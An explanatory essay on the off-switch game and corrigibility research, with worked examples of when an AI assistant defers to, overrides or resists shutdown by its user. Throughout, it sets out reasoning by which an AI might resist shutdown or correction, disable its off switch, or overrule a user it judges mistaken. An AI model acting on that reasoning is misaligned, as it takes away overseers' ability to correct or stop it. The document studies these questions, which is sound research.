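In a 1951 radio broadcast, the mathematician Alan Turing mentioned "turning off the power at strategic moments" as a way to keep machines subservient. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when an intelligent machine would let people do this. Their model is an assistance game with one action, one person and one off switch. In this game, an assistant that is unsure what the person wants has a reason not to disable the switch, and that reason weakens as the assistant learns.

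### The off-switch game

Suppose the assistant has an action in mind, such as moving the teacher's savings. Let U be what the action is worth to her compared with switching the assistant off, which counts as 0. She knows U, while the assistant has only a belief about it. The assistant moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass her, for example by disabling the switch. The result is worth U.
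- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means telling her what it plans to do and waiting. If she allows the action, the result is worth U, and if she switches the assistant off, it is worth 0.

As in any assistance game, both players want the best result for her. Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action worth U. The assistant's incentive to defer, Δ, is the expected value of deferring minus that of the better alternative:

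Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0}

When Δ is positive, the assistant does best by letting her decide whether to switch it off. When Δ is negative, it acts at once if E[U] is above 0 and switches itself off if E[U] is below 0.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' first theorem assumes the person never makes mistakes, so she allows the action if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Δ is then never negative, and it is positive whenever the assistant gives some probability to the action being good for her and some to its being bad. An assistant that decides alone must make the same choice, to act or to stop, whatever U turns out to be. If it defers, it gets the better result for each value of U, and the average of those results can't be lower than the average from always acting or always stopping. The same reasoning underlies a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which shows that, under certain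 assumptions, free information never makes a decision worse in expectation.

The argument depends on her decision being connected to U. If lightning were equally likely to switch the assistant off whether the action was good or bad, waiting for lightning could never be better than choosing the better of acting and stopping. So the assistant would have a reason to protect itself from lightning but not from her. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* uses a similar point against Thornley's theorem, which assumes that an agent doesn't mind whether it has tried to interfere with the shutdown button. An agent that cares about human preferences probably would mind, because an order to shut down is a credible signal that carrying on could be very bad.

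### The hotel example

Russell illustrates the game with an assistant considering an expensive hotel for its user. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, calls the user Alice and adds the possibility that her answer is misleading. At first the assistant thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first and Alice answers correctly, there is a 60% chance she approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance she refuses, in which case the value is 0. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18 on average.

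Now suppose the assistant has learned more about her and the range is −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40, and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The assistant still does better by deferring, but the advantage has fallen from 8 to 0.5.

Alice might also give the wrong answer, with probability ε whatever the hotel is worth to her. She then sometimes refuses a hotel she would like and sometimes approves one she would dislike. With the first range, the hotels she dislikes are worth −20 on average, so deferring is worth

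0.6 × (1 − ε) × 30 + 0.4 × ε × (−20) = 18 − 26ε

This equals 10, the value of booking at once, when ε is 8/26, or about 31%. With the second range, deferring is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

which equals 40 when ε is 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. The last row of the table extends the calculation to an assistant that is 99% sure she would like the hotel.

| Possible value to Alice | Chance she likes it | Book at once | Defer, if she never errs | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
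|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 60% | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 90% | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 99% | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

If Alice gives the wrong answer one time in twenty, she is well worth asking in the first row but not in the second, even though she is equally reliable in both. All three ranges are equally wide, so the assistant is no more certain of the hotel's exact value in the last row than in the first, but it is more certain that booking is the right decision. If the range were 10 to 110, the assistant would still know very little about how much she would enjoy the hotel, but it would gain nothing by asking.

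### People whose mistakes depend on the stakes

A fixed error rate makes Alice as likely to get a disastrous booking wrong as a trivial one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' second theorem assumes instead that the person is noisily rational:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

Here β has the opposite meaning from the β used earlier for how reliable a person is. At 0 she never errs, and as β grows her decisions approach coin flips. The theorem also assumes that the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The incentive to defer is then

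Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C)

The second part, |μ|·Pr(C), is the expected loss from letting her overrule the assistant. C is the event that she does the opposite of what the assistant would have done alone, and |μ| is how much better the assistant expects its own choice to be. If her interventions were random, this loss would be the only effect of deferring.

The first part is what the assistant gains because her interventions depend on U. The slope of π, written π′, measures how much more likely she is to allow an action if it is slightly better for her, and E[π′] is the average of this slope over the assistant's belief about U. The variance σ² measures how uncertain the assistant is about U. This part would be zero if she ignored U or if the assistant already knew it.

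The table gives the two parts when the assistant expects the action to be worth 10 and β is 5.

| Assistant's uncertainty, σ | Gain from her information | Cost of being overruled | Δ (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.57 | 3.24 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 1.55 | −0.98 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.19 | −1.19 |

As σ falls, she overrules the assistant less often on average, so the cost falls too. But the gain falls faster and reaches zero, while the cost levels off at |μ| times her chance of a mistake.

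With these two assumptions, the condition for deferring reduces to σ² > 2β|μ|. When μ is positive, the assistant's odds that the action is good for her by some amount v, rather than bad by the same amount, are exp(2μv/σ²). Her odds of judging correctly between the two are exp(v/β). The assistant should defer when her odds are better than its own, and this condition is the same for every v. As the assistant learns, σ² shrinks and its odds improve without limit, unless μ is exactly zero, while her odds don't change. The assistant therefore keeps deferring longest over close decisions, where μ is near zero and a wrong choice harms her least.

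### When the assistant knows the answer

The limiting case, where the assistant knows U exactly, is simple enough to work out directly. Deferring is worth π(U)·U.

- If U is positive, acting at once is worth U, so Δ = π(U)·U − U = −U·(1 − π(U)). This is the value of the action times the chance that she wrongly stops it.
- If U is negative, the assistant can switch itself off for 0, so Δ = π(U)·U. This is the harm times the chance that she wrongly allows it.

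A formula in the paper reverses the two cases, but the conclusion it supports is correct. In both cases, Δ is zero if the person never errs and negative if she might. An assistant with full knowledge therefore has no reason to disable or protect the switch if she never errs, but it has a reason to override her if she might.

The assistant is no longer indifferent if asking has even a small drawback. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, proved that if consulting the person lowers the payoff at all, an assistant with no uncertainty never does best by deferring, even to someone who never errs. The teacher's time is worth something, so an assistant that knew her preferences perfectly would have a slight reason not to wait for her answer.

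Overriding someone can be the right thing to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge how well it is driving. The problem for oversight is that an assistant with a very precise belief about the teacher would treat her objections in much the same way, because its calculation compares her reliability with its own and doesn't include the fact that she is an adult.

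### Learning from real comparisons

In the off-switch game, the assistant starts with a belief, and how it formed that belief isn't part of the model. Benavoli and colleagues added a learning step. The person first sends the assistant a set of comparisons, for instance between risottos with different amounts of butter. The assistant uses these to estimate the person's utility function, then chooses whether to act, do nothing or defer. As before, uncertainty was necessary for the assistant to defer to a fallible person, but it wasn't always enough.

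They also simulated 1,000 people with randomly drawn utility functions, who each supplied 30 noisy comparisons. One assistant kept only the single most probable utility function, as an ordinary neural network would. Three others also tracked their uncertainty, using different approximations to Bayes' rule. The first assistant never deferred, while the other three deferred in some cases and made fairly similar decisions.

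The assistant that never deferred kept only a best guess, but it had learned from the same comparisons as the others. Such an assistant can therefore lose its reason to accept correction without having learned much. This loss is easier to fix than one caused by real learning. In these simulations, a rough estimate of the remaining uncertainty was enough to fix it.

A further difficulty is that people can't rank some options. In the follow-up paper *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) proved that someone forced to choose between such options will look fallible to the assistant, because they may choose differently when the same options come up again. If the assistant mistakes the teacher's wavering between her friends and her grandchildren for fallibility, it has less reason to defer to her about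 where she lives.

### Which mistakes matter

Bell curves and noisily rational people are convenient assumptions, and Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, tried to do without them. In their version the assistant needs only five numbers: the probability that the action is good for the person, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and her chance of answering correctly in each case. Deferring beats acting at once when

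chance it is bad × chance she stops it × average loss > chance it is good × chance she stops it × average gain

The left side is the expected harm her interventions prevent, and the right side is the expected benefit they block.

Moving the teacher's savings is worth 12 more than leaving them where they are if she is the bolder type, and 8 less if she is the cautious type. Suppose she always refuses a fund that is wrong for her, but also refuses one in five that would be right. When the assistant is 70% sure that she is bold, her refusals prevent an expected loss of 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 and block an expected gain of 0.7 × 0.2 × 12 = 1.68, so the assistant should defer to her. When it is 99% sure, they prevent a loss of only 0.08 and block a gain of 2.38, so it should move the money. Refusing too often is sensible when strangers are offering her investments, but it gives an assistant that thinks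 it knows her a reason to overrule her.

Benavoli and colleagues criticise this version as unrealistic because it treats a mistaken person as someone who tries to minimise their own utility. But with only two options, every mistake means picking the worse one, so the assumption causes no error here. A more serious problem is that the five numbers are averages. Multiplying them is correct only if, within each group of actions, good and bad, her chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how much is at stake.

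For the second hotel range, if Alice is noisily rational with β = 5, she gives the wrong answer about 6.3% of the time, mostly about hotels she hardly cares about either way. Deferring looks about 1.2 worse than booking at once when calculated from the five averages, but an exact calculation shows it is about 0.2 better. She is therefore still worth asking, even though she errs about five times as often as the 1.2% limit for a fixed error rate. But for the third range, where the assistant is 99% sure, the exact calculation also favours booking without asking her.

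### Adding uncertainty on purpose

If a precise belief makes an assistant harder to correct, designers might make it less certain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where a company designs an assistant for customers it hasn't met. Each customer gives the assistant a noisy indication of what they want. The designer can program the assistant to treat this indication as noisier than it is, so the assistant stays less certain of what the customer wants.

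This strengthened the incentive to defer, but beyond a certain point it made the assistant less useful. The assistant was most valuable to customers when its uncertainty was exactly what the evidence justified. Its usefulness fell more sharply when it had more actions to choose from, because an assistant that discounts what it hears about a customer proposes poor actions, which the customer can only accept or refuse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that an overconfident assistant will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

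In the earlier table, an assistant whose evidence justifies σ = 5 expects to lose 0.98 by deferring on a single decision, out of the 10 it expects from acting at once. If its designers set σ to 20, it will defer anyway and the teacher will bear that loss. Many people would think a working off switch is worth a tenth of the benefit. But the calculation assumes that the assistant's evidence and its model of the teacher are right, which is when the switch is least needed. The designers would be accepting the loss to protect against errors that the calculation leaves out.

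### Obedience over many rounds

The off-switch game is played once, but an assistant that works for someone for years learns from every instruction. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a repeated version. In each round, the person orders an action, and the assistant then does whatever it thinks best. The person knows her preferences but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve them. The assistant learns about her preferences from her orders.

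Milli and colleagues measured the assistant's obedience, which is the probability that it does what it was told, and the extra reward it earns compared with an assistant that always obeys. Under its own assumptions, the assistant does best by maximising expected reward given its current belief. This policy never does worse in expectation than following orders, and it amounts to complete obedience only if the person never errs.

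They also proved that, in the long run, if the assistant's estimate converges on the person's true preferences, the extra reward approaches the most that anyone could gain by correcting her mistakes. Meanwhile, obedience falls to the probability that an order is the best one available. The assistant then follows an order only when it is optimal. Her orders no longer have any influence, because the assistant would take the same action if she ordered something else or nothing at all. An observer who saw it obey nine orders in ten might wrongly conclude that it was under control.

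In the simulations, the person and assistant faced ten actions per round, each described by ten features, such as price or distance. Milli and colleagues represented the person's preferences as weights on these features, drew the weights and features at random, and set β at 2. With that β, a person choosing between two actions picks the better one 73% of the time if it is worth 2 more to her. Obedience declined over the rounds, as the theorem predicts, and the extra reward rose to its maximum. When people were less rational, the assistant learned more slowly but eventually gained more by disobeying, since it had more mistakes to correct.

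How the assistant estimates the preferences affects how it behaves early on. Most of the simulations used a maximum likelihood estimate, which is the set of weights that makes the orders so far most probable, ignoring any prior. After a single order, the weights that explain it best are ones that make it the right order, so the assistant obeys if any such weights exist. Milli and colleagues proved that no other assistant of this general kind is more likely to obey the first order.

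The maximum likelihood assistant is also less sensitive to a wrong estimate of β. If it thinks the person is more careless than she is, it overestimates how strong her preferences are but still ranks the actions the same way. An assistant that weighs her orders against a prior would make the same mistake about β and rely less on her orders and more on the prior, which can change its ranking.

### Missing and surplus features

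These results assume that the assistant considers everything the person cares about. Milli and colleagues also tested assistants that considered too few features or too many. Those with too many were more obedient than they would have been with the correct list. The irrelevant features acted as noise, which the assistants gradually learned to ignore, and they still gained the maximum extra reward in the end. Assistants with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and some earned less than they would have by simply following orders.

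For example, suppose the assistant is choosing among three funds. It assumes that the teacher judges funds only by how much they hold in shares, and that more shares are either always better for her or always worse. The best fund must then be the one with the most shares or the one with the fewest. If she tells the assistant to choose the middle fund, no weights it considers would make that fund the best. It will disobey her every time she repeats the order, because it will interpret each order as a mistake.

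Milli and colleagues used the same fact to test whether an assistant's model is wrong. A maximum likelihood assistant with the correct list of features should nearly always agree with a first order. They had an assistant obey the first ten orders regardless of whether it agreed, and check, for each order taken alone, whether its best explanation would have led it to the same action. If the agreement was too low, the assistant concluded that its model was probably wrong and kept obeying. It did better than the ordinary assistant when features were missing, and as well when none were. The test detects only orders that the assistant can't explain at all, so it would miss a gap that lets the assistant find a wrong explanation for every order.

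In a 2021 interview with Dylan Hadfield-Menell on the AI safety podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan was uneasy about an assistant that calculates whether to obey, and asked about one that simply stops when told. Hadfield-Menell replied that the choice depends on how well designers have identified the features that matter. He said designers of a self-driving car may have identified them well enough to let the car calculate, especially since a passenger who suddenly takes the wheel may drive badly. Where designers are less sure, he thought the assistant should simply defer, at least for a long initial period. He also said that people would no longer need an off switch if the assistant's inferences were set up correctly and its uncertainty really had gone.

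This advice depends on the designers' confidence, and the assistant can't give them that confidence by examining its own belief, because an assistant that has left out a feature may be just as certain as one that has left out nothing. The simulations are too simple for designers to use in setting the length of the initial period, because real preferences are not random weights on a short list of features.

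### Assistants that do not value information

Neth argues that even an uncertain assistant with a correct model might not defer. One reason is that Good's theorem requires the assistant to maximise expected utility and to be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. An agent whose decision theory gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse free information because it could be misleading. Agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of single figures sometimes refuse it too. A realistic assistant can only approximate Bayes' rule, so it would have to allow for updating incorrectly. According to Neth, any chance of that, however small, means there is some situation in which refusing information maximises expected utility.

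Designers could avoid the unusual decision theories. Neth acknowledges this but points out that many people are especially averse to the worst outcomes and may want their assistants to be too. The argument about Bayes' rule is harder to avoid but also weaker, since it shows only that such situations exist, not that an assistant would meet them often. Neth answers that a single failure to defer could do irreversible damage. That is a good reason to doubt a claimed proof that an assistant will defer, but it gives no estimate of the risk.

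### Misleading answers

Neth's other objection is that the assistant may not learn what the person really prefers, because it mishears her or because she is lying or deceiving herself. The fixed error rate ε in the hotel example represents this possibility. Neth uses it to separate two options that the original game treats as one. An assistant can learn Alice's answer and then decide for itself, or it can defer, which commits it to doing what she says. Good's theorem covers only the first option.

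Suppose the range is −10 to 90 and 2% of answers are misleading. Deferring is worth 40.5 − 41 × 0.02 = 39.68, slightly less than the 40 from booking at once. If the assistant asks while keeping the right to ignore her, and she says no, it concludes there is an 84% chance she would dislike the hotel. But a hotel she dislikes is worth −5 on average, and one she likes is worth 45. Booking is still worth about 2.8, so the assistant books despite her refusal, even though it understood her answer and updated its belief correctly.

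One response is that this assistant is behaving sensibly, since Alice would probably be better off on average. Neth agrees that it looks sensible if its prior is reasonable, but designers turned to the off-switch game because they could not write down a person's utility function correctly. They hoped that an uncertain assistant would defer and so make up for their mistakes. When answers are misleading, whether the assistant defers depends on its prior over utility functions, which is presumably about as hard to write down correctly as the utility function itself. Russell imagines a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. In Neth's version, the assistant goes ahead without asking if it is confident enough that people would accept this and doubts their answers enough.

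## Why an assistant may resist correction before it has finished learning

In the off-switch game, the assistant can find out what the teacher wants only by letting her decide. A real assistant could also ask her questions, read her old letters or watch what she does next week. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out such sources is an important limitation of their model. They note that an assistant with other sources of information might have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know, and only then decide whether to act.

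The game also ends after a single decision, as does the more recent version by Benavoli and colleagues. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* points out that this leaves out a loss, because an assistant that shuts down in a longer game gives up everything it could have learned and done afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that this loss can outweigh the reason to defer even while the assistant is still very unsure what people want, which is known as the problem of fully updated deference.

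### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky set out the objection in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. The article starts with a situation that favours deference. An AI believes that one of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ or U₃, is correct, and considers each equally likely. No outcome is close to the best under all three. The AI also believes that people know which function is correct and would achieve fairly good outcomes under it if left to themselves.

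Suppose the AI leans towards U₁ and begins to act on it, and its programmers walk towards the shutdown button. People who wanted U₁ would not do that, so the AI rules it out and gives U₂ and U₃ 50% each. It has five options:

1. carry on with U₁;
2. switch to U₂;
3. switch to U₃;
4. pursue the average of U₂ and U₃;
5. shut down and leave people to pursue what they want.

The real choice is between the last two. The AI should shut down if

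0.5·U₂(v₂) + 0.5·U₃(v₃) > 0.5·U₂(m) + 0.5·U₃(m)

where v₂ is what people would achieve if U₂ is correct, v₃ is what they would achieve if U₃ is correct, and m is the best result the AI can get by pursuing the average. People can be much less capable than the AI and still satisfy this condition, because they know which function to aim for. The condition fails if a compromise works well enough. If the only candidates were paperclips and staples, for example, filling half the universe with each would probably score higher on average than anything people would do.

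Yudkowsky then adds a sixth option, in which the AI avoids shutdown, gathers as much evidence as possible about which function is correct, and then acts on what it has learned. People's only advantage over the AI was their knowledge, and under this plan the AI would acquire most of that knowledge while keeping its greater ability. It would then be fully updated and have no further reason to defer.

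### How much learning has to cost

Suppose the teacher has one main purpose for her savings, which could be an income for herself, an inheritance for her grandchildren or a gift to her old school. The assistant thinks these are equally likely. The best plan for her real purpose is worth 1, a plan for either of the other purposes is worth 0, and splitting the money does no better than guessing.

If the assistant acts now on one guess, the expected value is 1/3. If it shuts down, she manages the money herself and achieves 0.6, because she knows her purpose but is not a skilled investor. If it learns her purpose first and then acts, it achieves 1 − c, where c is the value lost by learning first, including through delay. Shutting down is better than guessing, but it is better than learning first only if c is more than 0.4. Finding out which of three purposes she has in mind should take a question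 or two, so c is probably far lower.

The comparison changes with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Guess now | Shut down | Learn first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning costs 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Learning costs 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Learning costs 0.1, and she would do nearly as well alone | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Learning costs 0.1 and gives the wrong answer 35% of the time | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
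| Learning costs 0.1, and there are 100 possible purposes | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The last row counts against the idea that broad uncertainty makes an assistant safe. With 100 possible purposes, a guess is almost worthless, but learning first is still better than shutting down. A longer list takes more questions to narrow down, but not many more, because a good yes-or-no question can halve it. If each question lowers the payoff by 0.02, narrowing down a thousand purposes takes about ten questions and lowers it by 0.2. A million purposes take about twenty questions and lower it by 0.4, and only then is shutting down as good as learning.

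The value of shutting down depends partly on what happens afterwards. If the teacher could have a fault repaired and switch the assistant back on the next day, she would lose very little, so the assistant would have little reason to resist a pause. It has much more reason to resist a permanent shutdown, or a replacement it expects to serve her badly.

An assistant may also give way because resisting is unlikely to work or would lose it too much. When learning reduces the payoff by 0.1, staying on is worth 0.3 more than shutting down. If the assistant has only a one in ten chance of preventing the shutdown, an attempt gains it 0.03 on average, so it won't try if it would lose more than that by trying. Arbital likewise notes that an AI may not fight over a small difference if fighting would lose more than it gains. But this reason for giving way depends on the assistant being weak, and would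 change if it became more capable.

### Resisting before learning anything

An assistant that plans ahead counts the future benefits of knowing its teacher's purpose before it has learned that purpose. Suppose it needs a year to learn what she wants, achieves nothing in that year, and then achieves 1 unit of value in every later year. Without it, she achieves 0.6 units a year. Over ten years, staying on is worth 9 units and shutting down 6. Over two years, staying on is worth 1 unit and shutting down 1.2. The break-even point is two and a half years, so an assistant that expects to serve her for longer has a reason to resist shutdown on its first day, when it knows least about her.

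This makes a long working life less reassuring. An assistant with many years ahead can spend longer learning before it does anything drastic, but it also loses more if someone switches it off while it is learning.

Arbital makes this argument using Bayes' rule. The assistant can't predict which utility function it will end up believing in, because if it could, it would believe in that one already. It can predict that it will end up confident in one of them, and that it will then want to act without interference. A sufficiently good planner would therefore be about as unwilling to accept shutdown now as it would be after learning everything. Yudkowsky thinks the reasoning ability of a very able person should be enough for this, and perhaps less would do.

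An assistant can have a reason to keep learning from people without having a reason to let them switch it off. If its teacher's preferences change every year, it will never finish learning them and will always have a reason to hear from her. But it can only hear from her while it is on, so that same reason may lead it to resist being switched off.

### Uncertainty the assistant cannot resolve

Designers might try to block the sixth option by giving the AI uncertainty that no observation could reduce, but Arbital argues that this would also remove the AI's reason to defer.

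Suppose people would act differently depending on whether U₂ or U₃ is correct. That makes it a good idea to leave matters to them, but it also lets the AI learn which function is correct by watching them. If people would instead act the same way in both cases, the AI learns nothing by watching them. But their actions must then work reasonably well under both functions, or the AI would have no reason to leave matters to them. If they would achieve 0.6 under either function, a more capable AI could follow the same compromise and achieve perhaps 0.7, so it again has no reason to shut down.

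A third possibility is that the correct function is unrelated to human behaviour. People would then be no better than the AI at pursuing it. Once the AI realised it could learn nothing more, its goal would in effect be fixed as the average of the remaining functions.

The argument is less decisive when people know something they can't pass on in time. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, studied versions of the off-switch game in which the person and the assistant each have private information (*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, 2024). In one example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained was meant for the old one or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

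| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks permission but can't say which code it has, she does best to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, because she can then infer from its question that the code is new. The assistant can't learn which system she has, so it still needs her to stop it from running new code on the old system, which is dangerous. But even though she never makes a mistake and they both want the same thing, under the best plan the assistant runs code without asking her half the time.

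Keeping the assistant ignorant does not reliably make it defer. Garber and colleagues proved that when the assistant and the person follow the best joint plan, giving the assistant less information or the person more information can make the assistant defer less often.

### What an order to stop tells the assistant

In the savings example, learning first is worth 0.9 to the teacher and shutting down is worth 0.6. If she knew this and never made mistakes, she would not press the button. When she does press it, the assistant has to decide whether she is mistaken or has noticed something wrong with its plan to learn first.

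Her order is a warning, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that it would be stronger if she could also express how worried she is. The paper compares the assistant to a dog that would like to eat something nasty it has found on a walk but prefers to drop it once its owner tells it to. An order can change what the assistant believes. If the assistant cares about respecting people's wishes, the order can also give it a further reason to stop, because carrying on would now mean defying someone.

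How much the teacher's order to shut down changes the assistant's beliefs depends on how likely it already thought a serious fault was. Suppose staying on is worth 0.9 if the assistant's way of learning is sound, and −5 if it has a fault that further learning would not reveal. The assistant should then shut down if it thinks the probability of such a fault is more than about 5%. Suppose also that the teacher always stops a faulty assistant and mistakenly stops a sound one 10% of the time. If the assistant initially gave a fault a probability of 1%, her order raises this to 9%, and it shuts down. If it started at 0.1%, her order raises this only to 1%, and it resists. If she mistakenly stopped a sound assistant only 1% of the time, her order would raise the probability from 0.1% to 9%, and the assistant would shut down.

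An order from a careful person can therefore stop a confident assistant if the assistant's prior allows for the right kind of fault. The difficulty described on Arbital is how to build that prior. If the assistant thinks only that its present estimate is wrong, it will correct the estimate and carry on. To stop, it would have to believe that its reasoning about its goal will reach the wrong answer even after it takes the order into account, and that people would do better. Nobody knows how to specify this belief so that the assistant wouldn't update it away.

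Yudkowsky compares this with a puzzle from decision theory called Death in Damascus. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has told you that whichever city you choose will be the wrong one. Some non-standard decision theories can represent this situation, and Yudkowsky suggests they might help represent an AI's doubts about its own reasoning. This is a research direction rather than a design, and it isn't clear that any decision theory gives the result Yudkowsky wants.

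### The exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky

Russell and Yudkowsky debated the objection in replies that Scott Alexander published in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley.

Alexander's post explains the objection with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, which it thinks is probably blue. People try to shut it down, pointing out that it might have the colour wrong. It asks what their favourite colour is, they say red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips. The AI wanted their correction about the colour, but it was never uncertain about making paperclips, so it had no reason to accept correction about that.

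Russell replied by applying the off-switch game to the sixth option, treating "do nothing, keep observing" as an action the AI might propose. If observing could do harm, for example by using up scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the AI can't be sure that people will allow it, so it should ask. Russell saw no problem with observing that is guaranteed to be harmless.

This is a good answer about observing, but the sixth option also includes what the AI does after observing. Yudkowsky replied that the AI can foresee when it will stop gathering evidence and start acting, and will defend itself now so that it can reach that point. Russell's own reasoning implies that the AI should ask permission for that whole plan, since the plan might do harm. But the AI may overrule a refusal because people sometimes err, as in the off-switch game.

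Russell's other main reply was that the objection assumes a badly designed prior. Russell thought the AI in the example could be completely certain of a terrible utility function only if its designers had decided in advance that people want one of three colours of paperclip and given everything else zero probability. Russell expects an assistant with a broad prior to converge gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission. A small error in the prior might not matter much. If maximising a slightly wrong function gave people 99.9% of what the correct one would, they would probably still be much better off than if they relied on their own efforts.

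Yudkowsky answered that the AI doesn't have to be certain. It stops exploring when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, then maximises the average of the remaining possibilities. The teacher's assistant did this on a small scale when it stopped asking about her attitude to risk after reaching 98.75% certainty. Yudkowsky expects that, for any learning rule people currently know how to write, this average will be so far from what people value that maximising it would destroy everything they care about. If he is right, Russell's 99.9% is far too optimistic.

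Russell and Yudkowsky agree that a rule for learning preferences is easier to write than the preferences themselves. Russell compared the problem to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing an algorithm and proving it correct is real progress even though nobody has yet written down the answer. Yudkowsky accepted that learning rules are progress towards what the post calls an aligned sovereign, a system so good that people never need to stop it. But they aren't progress towards a system that people can stop. If the designers left out a line of code, the AI would not let them add it later, because it would judge the change by the rule it already had.

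An uncertain assistant may therefore accept one kind of correction and resist another. If the teacher says that she cares more about her grandchildren than about her income, the assistant's rule for interpreting what she says treats this as useful evidence about her preferences. But if she asks a technician to change that rule, the assistant has the same reason to resist as any system with a fixed goal.

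Alexander declined to judge the debate but thought it depended on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct. That is a reasonable test of whether the result would be dangerous, but not of whether the AI would resist shutdown, because an AI with a correct model might resist too.

### Learners with correct assumptions

Alex Turner, who had spent two summers working at CHAI, had already asked Russell's side about this case in *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"* (2019). Turner accepted that Russell had a partial answer to the problem of wrong models, which was that designers could try to include the true utility function among the candidates and let the AI add features it had missed. But if they succeeded, Turner could not see what would prevent the AI from working out everything the person would do, updating its belief, and then no longer accepting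 correction. Turner added that this might be fine if people could be really confident that the AI had extracted their true preferences.

Turner worried more broadly that the approach requires many components to all be right. For example, the AI must correctly identify the person whose preferences it is supposed to learn. If it extrapolates the "preferences" of something slightly different, the results could be very bad.

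Elverlin's *Q and A with Stuart Russell in AISafety.com Reading Group* announced an online session where Russell would answer questions about the book, and linked to Turner's review. Russell's 2022 replies only partly answer Turner. They explain why a well-designed assistant would ask before doing anything risky while it is uncertain, but not why it would keep accepting correction once it had learned enough.

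Garber and colleagues later proved a more exact result that largely supports Turner. If the assistant observes everything relevant that the person observes, or if the person can tell it everything they know, there is a best joint plan in which the assistant never defers. In the file example, she would say which system she has, the assistant would run the code only when it matched, and the average would be 2. This result requires neither a wrong model nor human error.

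The proof also shows that if the assistant can tell the person everything it knows, an equally good plan exists in which it always defers. In the file example, it would tell her which code it has, she would decide, and the average would again be 2. Designers could choose this plan without lowering the average, provided that the person never errs, asking her has no drawbacks, and she can absorb everything the assistant knows. The teacher could easily take in one fact about a piece of code, but not everything the assistant has learned about thousands of funds.

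Full knowledge of someone's preferences doesn't always lead to resistance. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, list conditions under which an assistance-game agent shuts down whenever an attentive person would ask it to. The agent must know the person's values and what they have observed, and it must be able to bring about the shutdown. The person must also never request shutdown when carrying on would be better, so that the agent can trust every request. No one meets that last condition, including the teacher.

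The assistant may also know exactly what someone wants but lack a fact about the world. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this as a reason to keep an off switch even when the assistant knows the person's utility function. If the teacher has just heard that a fund manager is under investigation, the assistant has a good reason to obey her order to stop, however well it knows her preferences. But this reason also lasts only until she tells it the news.

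### The assumptions each side needs

Yudkowsky's conclusion that an uncertain assistant will resist shutdown depends on four assumptions:

- The assistant plans far enough ahead to take account of what it will learn later.
- While it stays on, it can learn most of what people know at an acceptable cost.
- It expects to use that knowledge better than people would.
- Even after an order to stop, it expects staying on to be worth more than shutting down.

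None of these requires a false belief about human preferences, or a prior that leaves out the true utility function. They could all hold for an assistant that has correctly estimated how often the teacher presses the button by mistake. But Yudkowsky's conclusion that the outcome would be catastrophic depends on a further assumption that the assistant will settle on a utility function far from the true one. In Arbital, Yudkowsky says that a prior that reliably led to the right function would reduce the problem of aligned superintelligence to building an AI with that prior. Designers could then let it improve itself at any speed. As of 2017, according to the article, critics had immediately found serious faults in every formal proposal for such a prior.

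Russell needs different assumptions for the assistant to accept correction and for it to produce good results. It will keep accepting correction only if people hardly ever stop it wrongly, or if it still thinks there is a real chance that staying on would do harm. Good results require that the utility functions it considers include the true one, or one close enough, and that it learns from people in the right way. If only the assumptions for good results hold, the assistant resists its teacher when she is mistaken and leaves her better off by her own standards. This is why Shah doesn't think a correct learner needs an off switch. But the teacher couldn't easily tell this assistant from one with a faulty prior, which could resist her just as confidently.

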